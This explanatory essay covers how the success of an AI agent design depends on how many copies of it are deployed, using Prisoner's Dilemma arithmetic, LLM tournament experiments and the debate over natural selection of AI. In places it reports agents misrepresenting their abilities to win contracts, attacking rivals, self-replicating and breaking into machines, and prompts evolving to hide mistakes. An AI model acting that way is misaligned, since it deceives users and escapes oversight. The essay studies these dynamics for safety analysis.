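# How the success of an AI agent design depends on how many copies of each design are deployed

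## Why the number of copies matters

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a company with little supervision, such as booking a room, haggling over a price or repricing a shop's stock. Many agents can run on the same design, and agents of different designs increasingly bargain with one another, compete for the same goods and use the same services. How well a design does depends partly on which other agents it meets, including copies of itself. A design that earns well when three copies are running may earn badly when three million are, or the other way round. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal behaviour, studies this kind of dependence, and much of it applies to software.

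### A worked case

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other is still worse than cooperating, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5. The game is the simplest example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if they all do.

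Repetition makes the game more interesting, because a player can then respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose that after every round there is a 10% chance that the match ends, which gives an average match of 10 rounds. Two designs take part. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever its opponent did in the round before. Always-defect defects in every round. The expected totals for a match are:

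- Two Tit for Tats cooperate throughout and earn 10 × 3 = 30 each.
- Tit for Tat against a defector earns 0 in the first round and then 1 in each of the nine that follow on average, a total of 9.
- The defector in that same match earns 5 and then nine times 1, a total of 14.
- Two defectors earn 10 × 1 = 10 each.

Always-defect beats Tit for Tat 14 to 9 when the two play each other, so anyone who compared the designs this way would pick always-defect. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does.

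Now put 24 agents together and let each play every other agent once, so that each plays 23 matches. Two of them run Tit for Tat and 22 always defect. Each Tit for Tat has one match with its fellow and 22 with defectors, and each defector has two matches with Tit for Tats and 21 with other defectors:

- Tit for Tat: (1 × 30) + (22 × 9) = 228
- Always-defect: (2 × 14) + (21 × 10) = 238

If people copy the designs that earn more and drop those that earn less, Tit for Tat shrinks. But swap one defector for a third Tit for Tat and the order reverses:

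- Tit for Tat: (2 × 30) + (21 × 9) = 249
- Always-defect: (3 × 14) + (20 × 10) = 242

Tit for Tat now grows, although neither program has changed by a single line.

The number of copies matters because Tit for Tat scores slightly less than a defector would in nearly every match and makes up the difference only in the few matches against its own copies. Against a defector, it scores 1 point less than a defector would (9 against 10). Against another Tit for Tat agent, it scores 16 more (30 against 14). The match between the two agents being compared puts Tit for Tat another 5 points behind. With two copies present, Tit for Tat's total minus the defector's is 16 − 21 − 5 = −10. With three, it is 32 − 20 − 5 = +7.

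| Copies of Tit for Tat (of 24) | Payoff of each Tit for Tat | Payoff of each defector | Total for all 24 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 230 | 5,520 |
| 1 | 207 | 234 | 5,589 |
| 2 | 228 | 238 | 5,692 |
| 3 | 249 | 242 | 5,829 |
| 12 | 438 | 278 | 8,592 |
| 23 | 669 | 322 | 15,709 |
| 24 | 690 | – | 16,560 |

Which design is better in this example depends on how many copies of each are deployed. Tit for Tat is the worse design with two copies or fewer and the better one with three or more, and its lead grows as its number of copies increases.

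With some pairs of designs, the same one does better however many copies of each are deployed. If the chance of a match ending after each round rises to 75%, the average match lasts one and a third rounds. Against Tit for Tat, another Tit for Tat then earns 4 and a defector earns about 5.3. Against a defector, Tit for Tat earns about 0.3 and another defector earns about 1.3. Always-defect therefore does better against either opponent, and adding copies of Tit for Tat doesn't change that. Whether the number of copies matters depends on the payoffs for each pair of designs.

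### Designs, copies and shares

A design is the model, prompt, strategy program, or combination of these that someone copies as a unit when deploying an agent again. A copy is one running agent of that design. For example, OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants that keep working in the background. They all run on the model GPT-6 Astra, but each has its own cloud computer and browser, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). At first glance, Dots are one design, and each user's Dot is a copy.

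The population mix is the number of copies of each design in an environment, and a design's share is its fraction of the total. In the worked case, Tit for Tat's share rises from 8.3% (2 of 24) to 12.5% (3 of 24). An agent's payoff is what it earns from its interactions, measured by whatever leads people to copy or drop its design. For a trading program, that is probably profit. For a personal assistant, it might be the money it saves its user or how often it gets what the user asked for.

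Frequency dependence means that a design's payoff changes with its share. It is positive if the design does better when common and negative if it does better when rare. Both kinds occur in ordinary uses of AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, points to new interoperability standards such as Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents built by different companies communicate. An agent design that can strike deals only through one such protocol has positive frequency dependence, because it finds hardly anyone to deal with while it is rare, and every further copy is another possible partner.

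Two personal assistants might try to book the same accommodation for the same date. If a design always goes for the best-rated room under a certain price, a single copy in a town gets the room. If a hundred copies try to book it, 99 have to settle for something else or pay more. The design therefore does worse as more copies are deployed, while a rival design that looks at the second-best room benefits because the others are competing for the best one.

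Whether a design spreads depends on how its payoff compares with the other design's in the same mix, not on whether its own payoff rises or falls as it becomes more common. In the table, a lone defector among 23 Tit for Tats earns 322, while a defector among defectors earns 230. Always-defect therefore earns more when it is rare, but Tit for Tat still beats it then, because Tit for Tat's payoff rises much faster as the defectors disappear.

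### Success and welfare

Welfare, the total payoff of all agents, can move in the opposite direction from a design's success. A population of 24 defectors earns 5,520 points in total. Replacing two of them with Tit for Tats raises the total to 5,692, but each Tit for Tat earns 228 points while each defector earns 238. Selection favors the higher-scoring design regardless of the total, so Tit for Tat declines.

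Under the 75% ending rule, a single defector placed among Tit for Tat agents earns more than any of them, so people copy it. Each agent that switches to defecting gains by doing so, but as defection spreads, the average score falls from 4 points a match to about 1.3.

Welfare in this sense also leaves out anyone who isn't an agent in the population. If the agents set prices for sellers and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, a population of cooperators has the greatest welfare even though customers pay higher prices.

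### Where the ideas came from

Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer don't strike an opponent that turns its side to them. Biologists used to explain such restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal, given how the others fight. They wrote five fighting strategies as computer programs, simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing and tabulated the average payoffs.

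Hawk fights all out until it is injured or its opponent retreats, while Mouse flees any dangerous attack. A Hawk earned 80 against a Mouse and −19.5 against another Hawk. A Mouse earned 29 against another Mouse and 19.5 against a Hawk. With only these two strategies in play, each does better than the other when it is rare, because a lone Hawk among Mice earns 80 while the Mice earn 29 against each other, and a lone Mouse among Hawks earns 19.5 while the Hawks earn −19.5 against each other.

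Retaliator, a more restrained strategy, fights dangerously only in reply to a dangerous attack, while Prober-Retaliator also occasionally attacks unprovoked. Probing helps only against Mouse. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type once Mouse makes up more than 7% of the population. The outcome between these two strategies therefore depended on how common a third was, even though Mouse would never become the main type or even common. The same paper introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly one that no sufficiently rare newcomer can outperform once nearly everyone has adopted it.

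Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each submitted program played every other, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against a field of 14 and the second against a field of 63. Axelrod then simulated later rounds in which each program's number of copies depended on its score. One entry, Harrington, scored well against programs that were easy to exploit, and it grew alongside the leaders for about 200 generations. Those programs died out during that time, and Harrington had also died out by the thousandth generation.

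Tit for Tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments depended on which strategies it played against, though for decades many readers took the results to show that it was simply the best strategy. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, tested this by getting the surviving Fortran code of all 63 programs to run again. Over 25,000 repetitions, Tit for Tat won about 63% of the time, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won most of the rest. Tit for Tat was still the most frequent winner when they added one to four outside strategies. But when they put the old programs into a field of 272, the best of them, Borufsen's, came 16th.

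They attribute Tit for Tat's results to the programs it played against. Entrants to the second tournament knew that Tit for Tat had won the first, and many wrote programs designed to cooperate with it, so the average program cooperated 75% of the time. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports a similar finding from a study of 195 strategies, that those that excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against more varied opponents. Tit for Tat is a good design for a population of reciprocators, but it may not deserve its reputation as a good design in general.

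### From tournament programs to deployed agents

Language models can replace the hand-written programs. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with the same payoffs and population size as the worked case. The 24 agents started as two copies each of twelve designs. Ten designs were classic strategies, and the other two were models from Google and OpenAI, which received the rules, the chance that the match would end and the history of the match before every move. After each of five phases, the researchers reallotted the 24 places according to score, using a rule that exaggerated differences in score.

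In the tournament with newer models and a 10% chance of ending, OpenAI's agent went from two copies to three and Google's Gemini stayed at two. With a 75% chance of ending, Gemini went from two copies to 16 and OpenAI's agent disappeared by the third phase. Gemini had switched to defecting almost always, while OpenAI's agent cooperated on 96% of its moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that have since been surpassed, so a change from two copies to three means little. The collapse of OpenAI's agent at 75% is too large to dismiss for those reasons, and it is the result the payoffs predict.

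In that run, Gemini took two thirds of the places and OpenAI's agent disappeared, yet their average scores per move were almost equal, at 2.207 and 2.171. This is probably because they earned those scores in different populations. OpenAI's agent played only in the first two phases, when there were still plenty of cooperators. Gemini also played in later phases, when nearly every opponent defected and many were copies of Gemini itself.

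The numbers are much larger outside the laboratory. Meta's assistant Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user, as Constantin reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI opened its competing Dots to more users on 2 December, as Forlini wrote in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). When designs are this common, an assistant that bargains with other people's assistants will quite often face a copy of itself. A developer who tests only against rival products will miss this case. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when many users and organisations control the agents, there may be no one who can observe the whole system. A company may therefore have to choose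 a design without knowing the mix of designs in use, which determines how well its own will do.

### The order of work

Analyzing a real environment starts with defining what counts as a design and what makes its copies multiply, because the totals above don't predict which designs spread if people copy agents for some other reason. The second step is to measure each design's payoff in several different mixes. These measurements can show whether a few copies of a new design get higher payoffs than the incumbent, the design that nearly all agents run, or whether the new design must first reach a threshold share, as Tit for Tat must. The third step is to predict where the mix settles, usually with the replicator equation, in which a design's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

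The worked case also assumed that agents meet only in pairs and share no common resource, that each copy chooses independently, and that, before play begins, a copy can't tell whether another agent shares its design. Deployed agents can violate all three assumptions, and each violation changes the calculation differently. The predictions then need to be checked against the record of agents that compete in real markets.

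## Deciding what counts as a design, and how copies multiply

The worked case rests on three assumptions: people copied whole strategy programs, they copied the ones that scored higher, and the score was the sum of points from 23 matches. For agents in real use, an analyst has to check each assumption against the environment, because people may copy only part of an agent, copies may multiply in ways other than imitation, and the payoff that drives copying may have little to do with what users want. If any assumption is wrong, the design predicted to win may lose.

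### What people copy

An agent built on a language model has parts that people can copy separately. These include the model, which is the trained network that produces the text, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before any task. Some developers might copy only an attitude, such as "bargain hard", and let the model turn it into a strategy. Others might have the model write its strategy once as program code, which then runs and spreads without the model, much as Tit for Tat did.

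Even when payoffs stay the same, which design spreads can depend on whether users copy only the model or the model together with its prompt. Suppose that two models can each run with a patient prompt or a hasty one. Model A earns 10 with the patient prompt and 4 with the hasty one, while model B earns 9 and 3, so A is better by a point with either prompt. But if 80% of A's users have the hasty prompt and 80% of B's users have the patient one, A averages 5.2 and B averages 7.8. If users switch to the model with the higher average but keep their own prompts, B spreads, and everyone who switches to it loses a point. If they copy the whole set-up of whoever earns most, A with the patient prompt spreads instead.

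The language of a prompt can be part of what defines a design. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on various networks. Their strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which replicated and mutated over 100 generations. The Hindi populations drifted toward defection, while the English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies. An analyst who counted translations of a prompt as one design would have missed this difference.

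An analyst can also define the unit too narrowly. If someone rewords a prompt slightly each time they copy it, every agent has a unique prompt. If the analyst counts by exact wording, each design always has one copy and its share never changes. The analyst has to group prompts more loosely, either by descent (all prompts that go back to the same ancestor) or by a trait, such as whether the prompt asks the agent to write out its working.

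### How copies multiply

The simplest process is imitation, in which users who see others doing better switch to the designs those others run. The section on shared resources describes a model of 512 such users. Bankruptcy instead removes any agent that falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of how the others are doing.

The 24 agents from the worked case show how much this can matter. With three copies of Tit for Tat, each copy earns 249 and each defector earns 242, so Tit for Tat spreads if agents imitate whoever earns more. Suppose instead that agents don't imitate each other but close down if they earn less than some minimum. Every agent survives and the mix stays the same if the minimum is 240, but a minimum of 245 closes all 21 defectors at once. If their replacements copy the survivors, all 24 agents then play Tit for Tat.

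Firms add another complication because one decision to switch suppliers can move thousands of copies. In the worked case, a lone user among defectors has no reason to switch to Tit for Tat, because it would earn 207 instead of 230. But a firm that runs three of the 24 agents and switches them together raises each one's earnings from 230 to 249, because three copies are enough to pass the threshold at which Tit for Tat does better than defecting.

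Retraining changes a design in place. When a developer updates a hosted model, it may move users to the new version without their choosing it, and may withdraw the old one even if it was earning well. What carries over to the new version depends on which data, methods and earlier models the developer reuses.

Agents can also make the copying decision themselves, at least in simulations. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid where they gathered energy, died when it ran out, and could spend 150 units of it on an offspring. The agents weren't told to reproduce. In a population running GPT-4o-mini, most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, but a substantial minority saved up much more first. Because energy in a process like this produces copies only when an agent spends it, a design that gathers a lot and hoards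 it could end up with fewer copies than one that gathers less and spends it.

### The payoff that drives copying

Users want an agent that gets things right, but they can select for one only if they can tell when it does. In Project Deal, a trading experiment described in the next section, users with a worse agent didn't notice. A company that buys a million answers a day can check the bill much more easily than the answers. A design's payoff therefore depends on what buyers measure, and its other qualities matter only to the extent that they correlate with those measurements.

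In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran much the same population of agents under different payment rules. Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round, every agent had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which Sonnet had produced by rewriting a plain two-sentence prompt.

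Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 a round for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined each wrong answer 500 units. In the other, they ignored errors and charged 1 unit per output token (a token is a word or a piece of one, and providers usually bill by the token). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and its replacement got a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five agents with the highest profit per round.

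Nobody told the agents or the model that reworded the prompts what the payment rule was. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not adjust to the market on purpose.

The rules imply two different ways to stay solvent. Where errors cost 500, a right answer nets 100 and a wrong one loses 400, so an agent has to be right 80% of the time to break even. Where tokens cost money, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, whether or not the answer is right. The first agents met neither standard, losing on average a little over 200 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt them in about five rounds.

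Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies. In every round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds for each condition. A founding lineage is one of the 20 original agents together with all its descendants.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left at the end | Share of the largest lineage |
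|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Where errors were expensive, prompts came to include instructions to be rigorous, work step by step and double-check. Where tokens were expensive, they came to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy collapsed there, although a wrong answer earned no more than a right one. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and between 0.78 and 0.82 within each condition. This is probably because Sonnet multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Charging for tokens therefore removed the agents that wrote out their steps, which lowered accuracy.

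Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%, without any selection. The rise wasn't statistically significant across ten runs, but it suggests that Sonnet tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewords them. Some of the improvement where errors were fined may have the same cause, though the 94% accuracy there is significantly higher than 67%. The neutral condition also replaced agents more often (two a round against an average of 0.74), which meant more rewording, so the comparison probably understates the effect of selection.

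In the token market, selection appears to have overcome that tendency. The final 10% is therefore even more striking compared with the neutral 67% than with the starting 37%. Only the rise in token use under fines (443, against 383 in the neutral condition) could plausibly be due to chance or rewording. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the other three changes to selection.

Lineage counts also need careful interpretation. About two thirds of the founding lineages died out by luck alone even in the neutral condition, so a lineage that has grown isn't necessarily better. But in eight of the ten token-market runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. An analyst who treated the model as the design would have seen none of this, because every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout.

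The size of the collapse probably depends on the task. Long multiplication is unusually hard to do without writing anything down, and an agent with a calculator could have been both brief and right. The experiment also used only one model, and the researchers had already adjusted the rewording instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The experiment shows that a payment rule can change a population of agents in ways nobody asked for, but not how often that happens in real markets.

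### Selection without frequency dependence

Selection in these markets is not frequency-dependent, because an agent's earnings depend only on its own answer and its own tokens. Its balance after each round would be the same whatever the other 19 prompts were. The other agents affect only whether it ranks among the top five and so gets copied.

You can't tell from a graph of shares over time which kind of selection is at work. Silent calculators taking over a token market and Tit for Tat taking over from three copies would both appear as rising curves. Telling them apart requires running the same designs in at least two mixes, with the same tasks and payment rules, and comparing what each design earns. If each design's payoff stays the same across mixes, apart from noise, there is no frequency dependence. Starting the population from different mixes is a useful second check. A design with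 a constant advantage tends to grow even from a single copy, though it may die out by bad luck, whereas Tit for Tat shrinks from two copies and grows from three.

A small change to the rules would make the number of copies matter. Suppose agents still earn 100 for any answer and pay for tokens, but those that answer correctly also share a prize of 2,000 units. Careful agents use 400 tokens and are always right, while hasty agents use 100 tokens and are always wrong. The hasty agents break even in any mix. With six careful agents, each makes a profit of 33, but with seven, each loses 14. The careful design now does better than the hasty one when it is rare and worse when it is common, so measuring profits in a single mix would show only one of these outcomes.

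In an earlier experiment, payoffs did depend on the other agents, but there was no neutral condition. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a social dilemma in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others, so agents could benefit from a reputation for generosity. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This cycle ran for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the break between generations could represent users abandoning agents that do worse than their peers' agents, or providers changing the prompts or models of agents that underperform.

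Average resources grew over the generations among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably grow with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and shrank slightly with GPT-4o. All three models are now long out of date. Cooperation grew in the three of Claude's five runs where agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average in the first generation, but not in the two where they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation grows only when initial generosity is above some threshold. That would be a case of positive frequency dependence, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

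It is less clear that selection caused the difference between the models. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. These tendencies could raise or lower giving even if the survivors were picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge the problem and propose testing new strategies against a fixed population. A neutral condition like the one Pilgrim and colleagues later used would also have helped.

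The experiment also can't show which model would spread, because every agent in a run used the same one. A population of generous Claude agents ends up rich, but a single stingy agent running another model might end up even richer among them.

### Whether natural selection applies to AI agents

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI agents in general and will favour selfish ones. Behaviour is selfish in this sense if it helps an agent's information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The argument begins with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection.

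The first condition is variation. Hendrycks expects many different agents rather than one dominant system, because companies, armies and private users will adapt models to their own needs. The second is inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention. New versions have to resemble earlier ones, which can happen through copying a model's code, imitating its behaviour or reusing its training data. The third is differential success, which means that some versions spread faster than others. This happens when buyers prefer one product and competitors imitate it.

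If all three conditions hold, the population will change, but the conditions don't determine the direction. To predict that, Hendrycks also needs the premise that selfish agents get copied more. One example compares an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught". The second agent has every option the first has and some extra ones, so it will sometimes do better. Hendrycks argues that firms under competitive pressure will therefore adopt the second agent, and that the same pressure will lead them to supervise their agents less.

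The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), object mainly to the last premise. They point out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many docile breeds because people don't breed from dogs that bite. They think what matters is who controls reproduction. As long as humans decide which systems to copy, AI is domesticated, and selfishness spreads only if those humans reward it. If agents copied themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", which Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks would be dangerous. They also accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and could breed AI systems to kill.

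Competition need not make products more dangerous, in their view. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The comparison holds where buyers can see what they are getting. A plane crash makes the news, but a wrong answer to a multiplication problem goes unnoticed unless somebody checks it. The token market is an example of competition in which nobody checks.

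In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. But they don't find domestication very reassuring. In passages quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), they argue that nobody is in overall control when anyone can download and modify a model. Even if its developer selects for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without central control, and that any harm would come from what people want, as with cigarettes, rather than from blind evolution.

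Boudry is right that selection by many people differs from blind selection, but the difference matters less than it may seem for predicting which design spreads. A design that holds attention will multiply wherever holding attention leads to more copies, whether the people copying it planned that result or only followed their sales figures.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, and that whether a deployed model deceives anyone doesn't affect how many times it is copied.

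Whether that is true depends on the unit. It is plausible for a model's weights, since the developer decides what goes into the next version and will probably try to train deception out, but less so for prompts, which users can copy from one another within hours. If buyers pay for answers that look right, a prompt that makes an agent hide its mistakes can end up with more copies than an honest one. In an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026), summarised by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions along the way. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent revised only its own instructions, so no prompt spread through a population, but the result does show that deception can help an agent win contracts.

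The token market offers some support for the claim in the title of Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The market's agents became useless to anyone who wanted a correct answer, but they did so by writing less, and none of them took anything from another agent. One can call this selfish in Hendrycks's sense, since short answers helped their prompts spread, but the payment rule and the correlation between the two traits already explain it.

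Experiments can also produce selfish behaviour that selection didn't cause. Masumori and Ikegami placed pairs of agents in a setting with almost no energy left, and GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, the rate fell to 16.7%. The agents hadn't been through generations of competition before those attacks, and the effect of the wording fits Boudry's suggestion that models often continue the kind of story they are placed in.

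The experiments bear most directly on Hendrycks's premise of differential success. Pilgrim and colleagues built in variation and inheritance, then showed that a market rule was enough to change the population without anyone choosing which prompts to keep. That counts against the idea that people control the outcome if they control the rules. The experiments favour Boudry and Friederich on the premise that selfish agents win, because the same procedure produced careful agents under one payment rule and useless ones under another.

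None of these experiments tests whether agents will come to control their own copying in the outside world, which is what the two sides disagree about most. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, and broke into other machines to do so, but they acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability. For natural selection to take over, the copies would also have to differ in ways they pass on, and some would have to outlast others while humans tried to remove them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for when a deployment is evolvable enough to need controls. Boudry still considers the danger distant, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

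## Measuring a design's payoff in different population mixes

Anyone can calculate the payoffs in the worked case, because both programs are a line or two long. For two language models negotiating the price of a bicycle, the analyst has to run them in several mixes and record what they earn, because nobody can calculate the payoffs directly.

Researchers call this procedure empirical game-theoretic analysis. The analyst picks a few designs, fills a simulated environment with agents in a chosen mix, runs the simulation many times and averages what each design earned, then does the same for the next mix. The result is a payoff table with a row for each mix, which the analyst can study like any other game. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) trace the method to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation and to the IBM group he then joined. In 2002 Walsh,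 Das, Tesauro and Kephart used such a table to study pricing and bidding games with up to 20 agents and three strategies.

### Two ways to read a payoff table

Wellman and colleagues work through a small auction. Three bidders compete for three items that go on sale one after another, and the highest bidder for each item pays what it bid. Each bidder works out how much the next item would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that: 30%, 50% or 70%. They ran every mix 10,000 times. These are the average payoffs in the four mixes without a 70% bidder:

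| Bidders at 30% | Bidders at 50% | Payoff of each 30% bidder | Payoff of each 50% bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 51.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 36.8 |

Each row shows which design earns more in that mix. The 30% design earns slightly more when there are two 30% bidders, but 4 points less when there is only one.

Comparing rows shows how much a single bidder would gain by switching. When two agents bid 50%, each earns 40.9. If one of them switched to 30%, there would be two 30% bidders, and the agent that switched would earn 44.7. Switching to 30% increases the bidder's earnings in every row, but the gain in the last row is only 0.1, which even 10,000 runs may not be enough to establish.

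With one 30% bidder and two 50% bidders, the two readings give opposite predictions. Users who copy whoever earns more would all end up bidding 50%, while users who try both designs and keep the better one would move to 30%. The predictions differ because the 30% bidder faces two 50% bidders, while each 50% bidder faces one 30% bidder and one 50% bidder. In a large population this difference is negligible, because every agent faces almost the same rivals. In a small one, the analyst has to know how users choose designs before using the table to make predictions.

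### When a table of pairs is enough

In the worked case, four numbers (30, 9, 14 and 10) were enough to fill in every row for 24 agents, because each agent's total was the sum of its payoffs from two-player matches and no match affected any other. For 12 designs that interact this way, an analyst needs to test 78 pairings, including each design against itself, and can then calculate the payoffs for a population of any size.

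A table of pairwise payoffs is not enough when a third agent can change what two others earn from each other. In the auction table, the payoff of a 30% bidder falls by 6.8, from 51.5 to 44.7, when one rival moves from 30% to 50%, and by another 7.8 when the second rival does the same. The two falls would be equal if payoffs added up over pairs. They are close, so a pairwise table would be a fair approximation here. It would be useless for an online service that fails when the hundredth agent connects, because tests with two agents would never trigger the failure.

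Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, needed both kinds of measurement. They gave a small Google model, Gemma 3, three personas (neutral, benevolent and deceptive) and had them play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, which produced a three-by-three payoff table. They also had groups of four play a game in which apples keep growing only if enough agents clean instead of harvesting. Payoffs in that game depend on all four agents at once, so they measured whole groups, covering ten of the 15 possible mixes.

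### How many mixes there are

If *n* agents each run one of *d* designs, the number of different mixes is

(*n* + *d* − 1)! / (*n*! × (*d* − 1)!)

With three designs and 20 agents, there are 231 possible mixes. With 12 designs and 24 agents, the size of the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, there are 417,225,900. Running each of those mixes once, at one second per run, would take about 13 years.

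Realistic simulations take much longer than a second. From the early 2000s, researchers entered programs in the Trading Agent Competition, a series of simulated markets. In one market, the agents acted as computer manufacturers, buying parts and selling finished computers over a simulated year, and a single run took seven hours of processor time. Running 231 mixes 100 times each would take one processor 18 years.

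The formula treats populations with the same number of copies of each design as one mix, which greatly reduces the number of mixes. If it mattered which agent ran which design, three designs among 20 agents would make about 3.5 billion combinations. Grouping populations this way is valid only if the agents are interchangeable. If they have different roles, the analyst has to count the mixes within each role and multiply the counts. Ten buyers and ten sellers choosing among three designs make 66 × 66 = 4,356 mixes.

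### Running fewer of them

One shortcut is to move agents in blocks, such as treating 24 agents as four blocks of six, with every agent in a block running the same design. That leaves 1,365 mixes for 12 designs, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose all 24 agents in the worked case defect and earn 230 each. If one block switches to Tit for Tat, its six members earn 312 each, but a single agent that switched would earn only 207. Tit for Tat earns more than defection only when there are at least three copies, and blocks of six leave out the cases with one or two. The block result would still be correct for a firm that moves six agents at a time.

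A better method lets one agent choose alone and puts only the others in blocks. The simplest version tests one agent of each design among 23 copies of each design. With 12 designs, this takes 12 × 12 = 144 mixes. It gives the correct value of 207 for the lone switcher. The analyst then estimates payoffs between the extremes with a straight line, which is exact for Tit for Tat because payoffs add up over pairs, but would be badly wrong for the service that fails at the hundredth agent. Versions with more blocks test more of the intermediate mixes. According to Wellman and colleagues, Brinkman used four or six players in 2018 to represent financial markets with up to 216 agents, and found that the error was small compared with the markets' ordinary variability. The error is not guaranteed to be small in other games.

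Analysts can also run some mixes and estimate the rest. For example, they could estimate a 40% bidder's payoff in the auction by averaging the payoffs of 30% and 50% bidders facing the same opponents. Against two 30% bidders, this predicts 47.85, but simulation gave 50.48. A 30% bidder facing those opponents earns 51.5, so the estimate makes the 40% bidder's disadvantage look more than three times as large as it is. Averaging between designs also requires designs that lie on a scale, and there is no halfway point between two prompts. But the number of copies is a scale for any design, so analysts can fit a curve across mixes for language-model agents too.

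Finally, one can run only the mixes that a particular question requires. To check whether any single agent would gain by leaving a population of 24 identical agents, one needs to run only that population and the 11 mixes in which one agent has switched to another design. This leaves out every other mix in which the population might settle, and it misses newcomers that succeed only in groups, as Tit for Tat does.

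| Method | Runs needed for 12 designs, 24 agents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every mix | 417,225,900 mixes | Nothing |
| Four blocks of six | 1,365 mixes | What happens when one agent switches |
| One agent among 23 identical others | 144 mixes | Mixes in the middle |
| Pairs only | 78 pairings | Any effect of third parties |
| One population and its single switches | 12 mixes | Other outcomes, and newcomers in groups |

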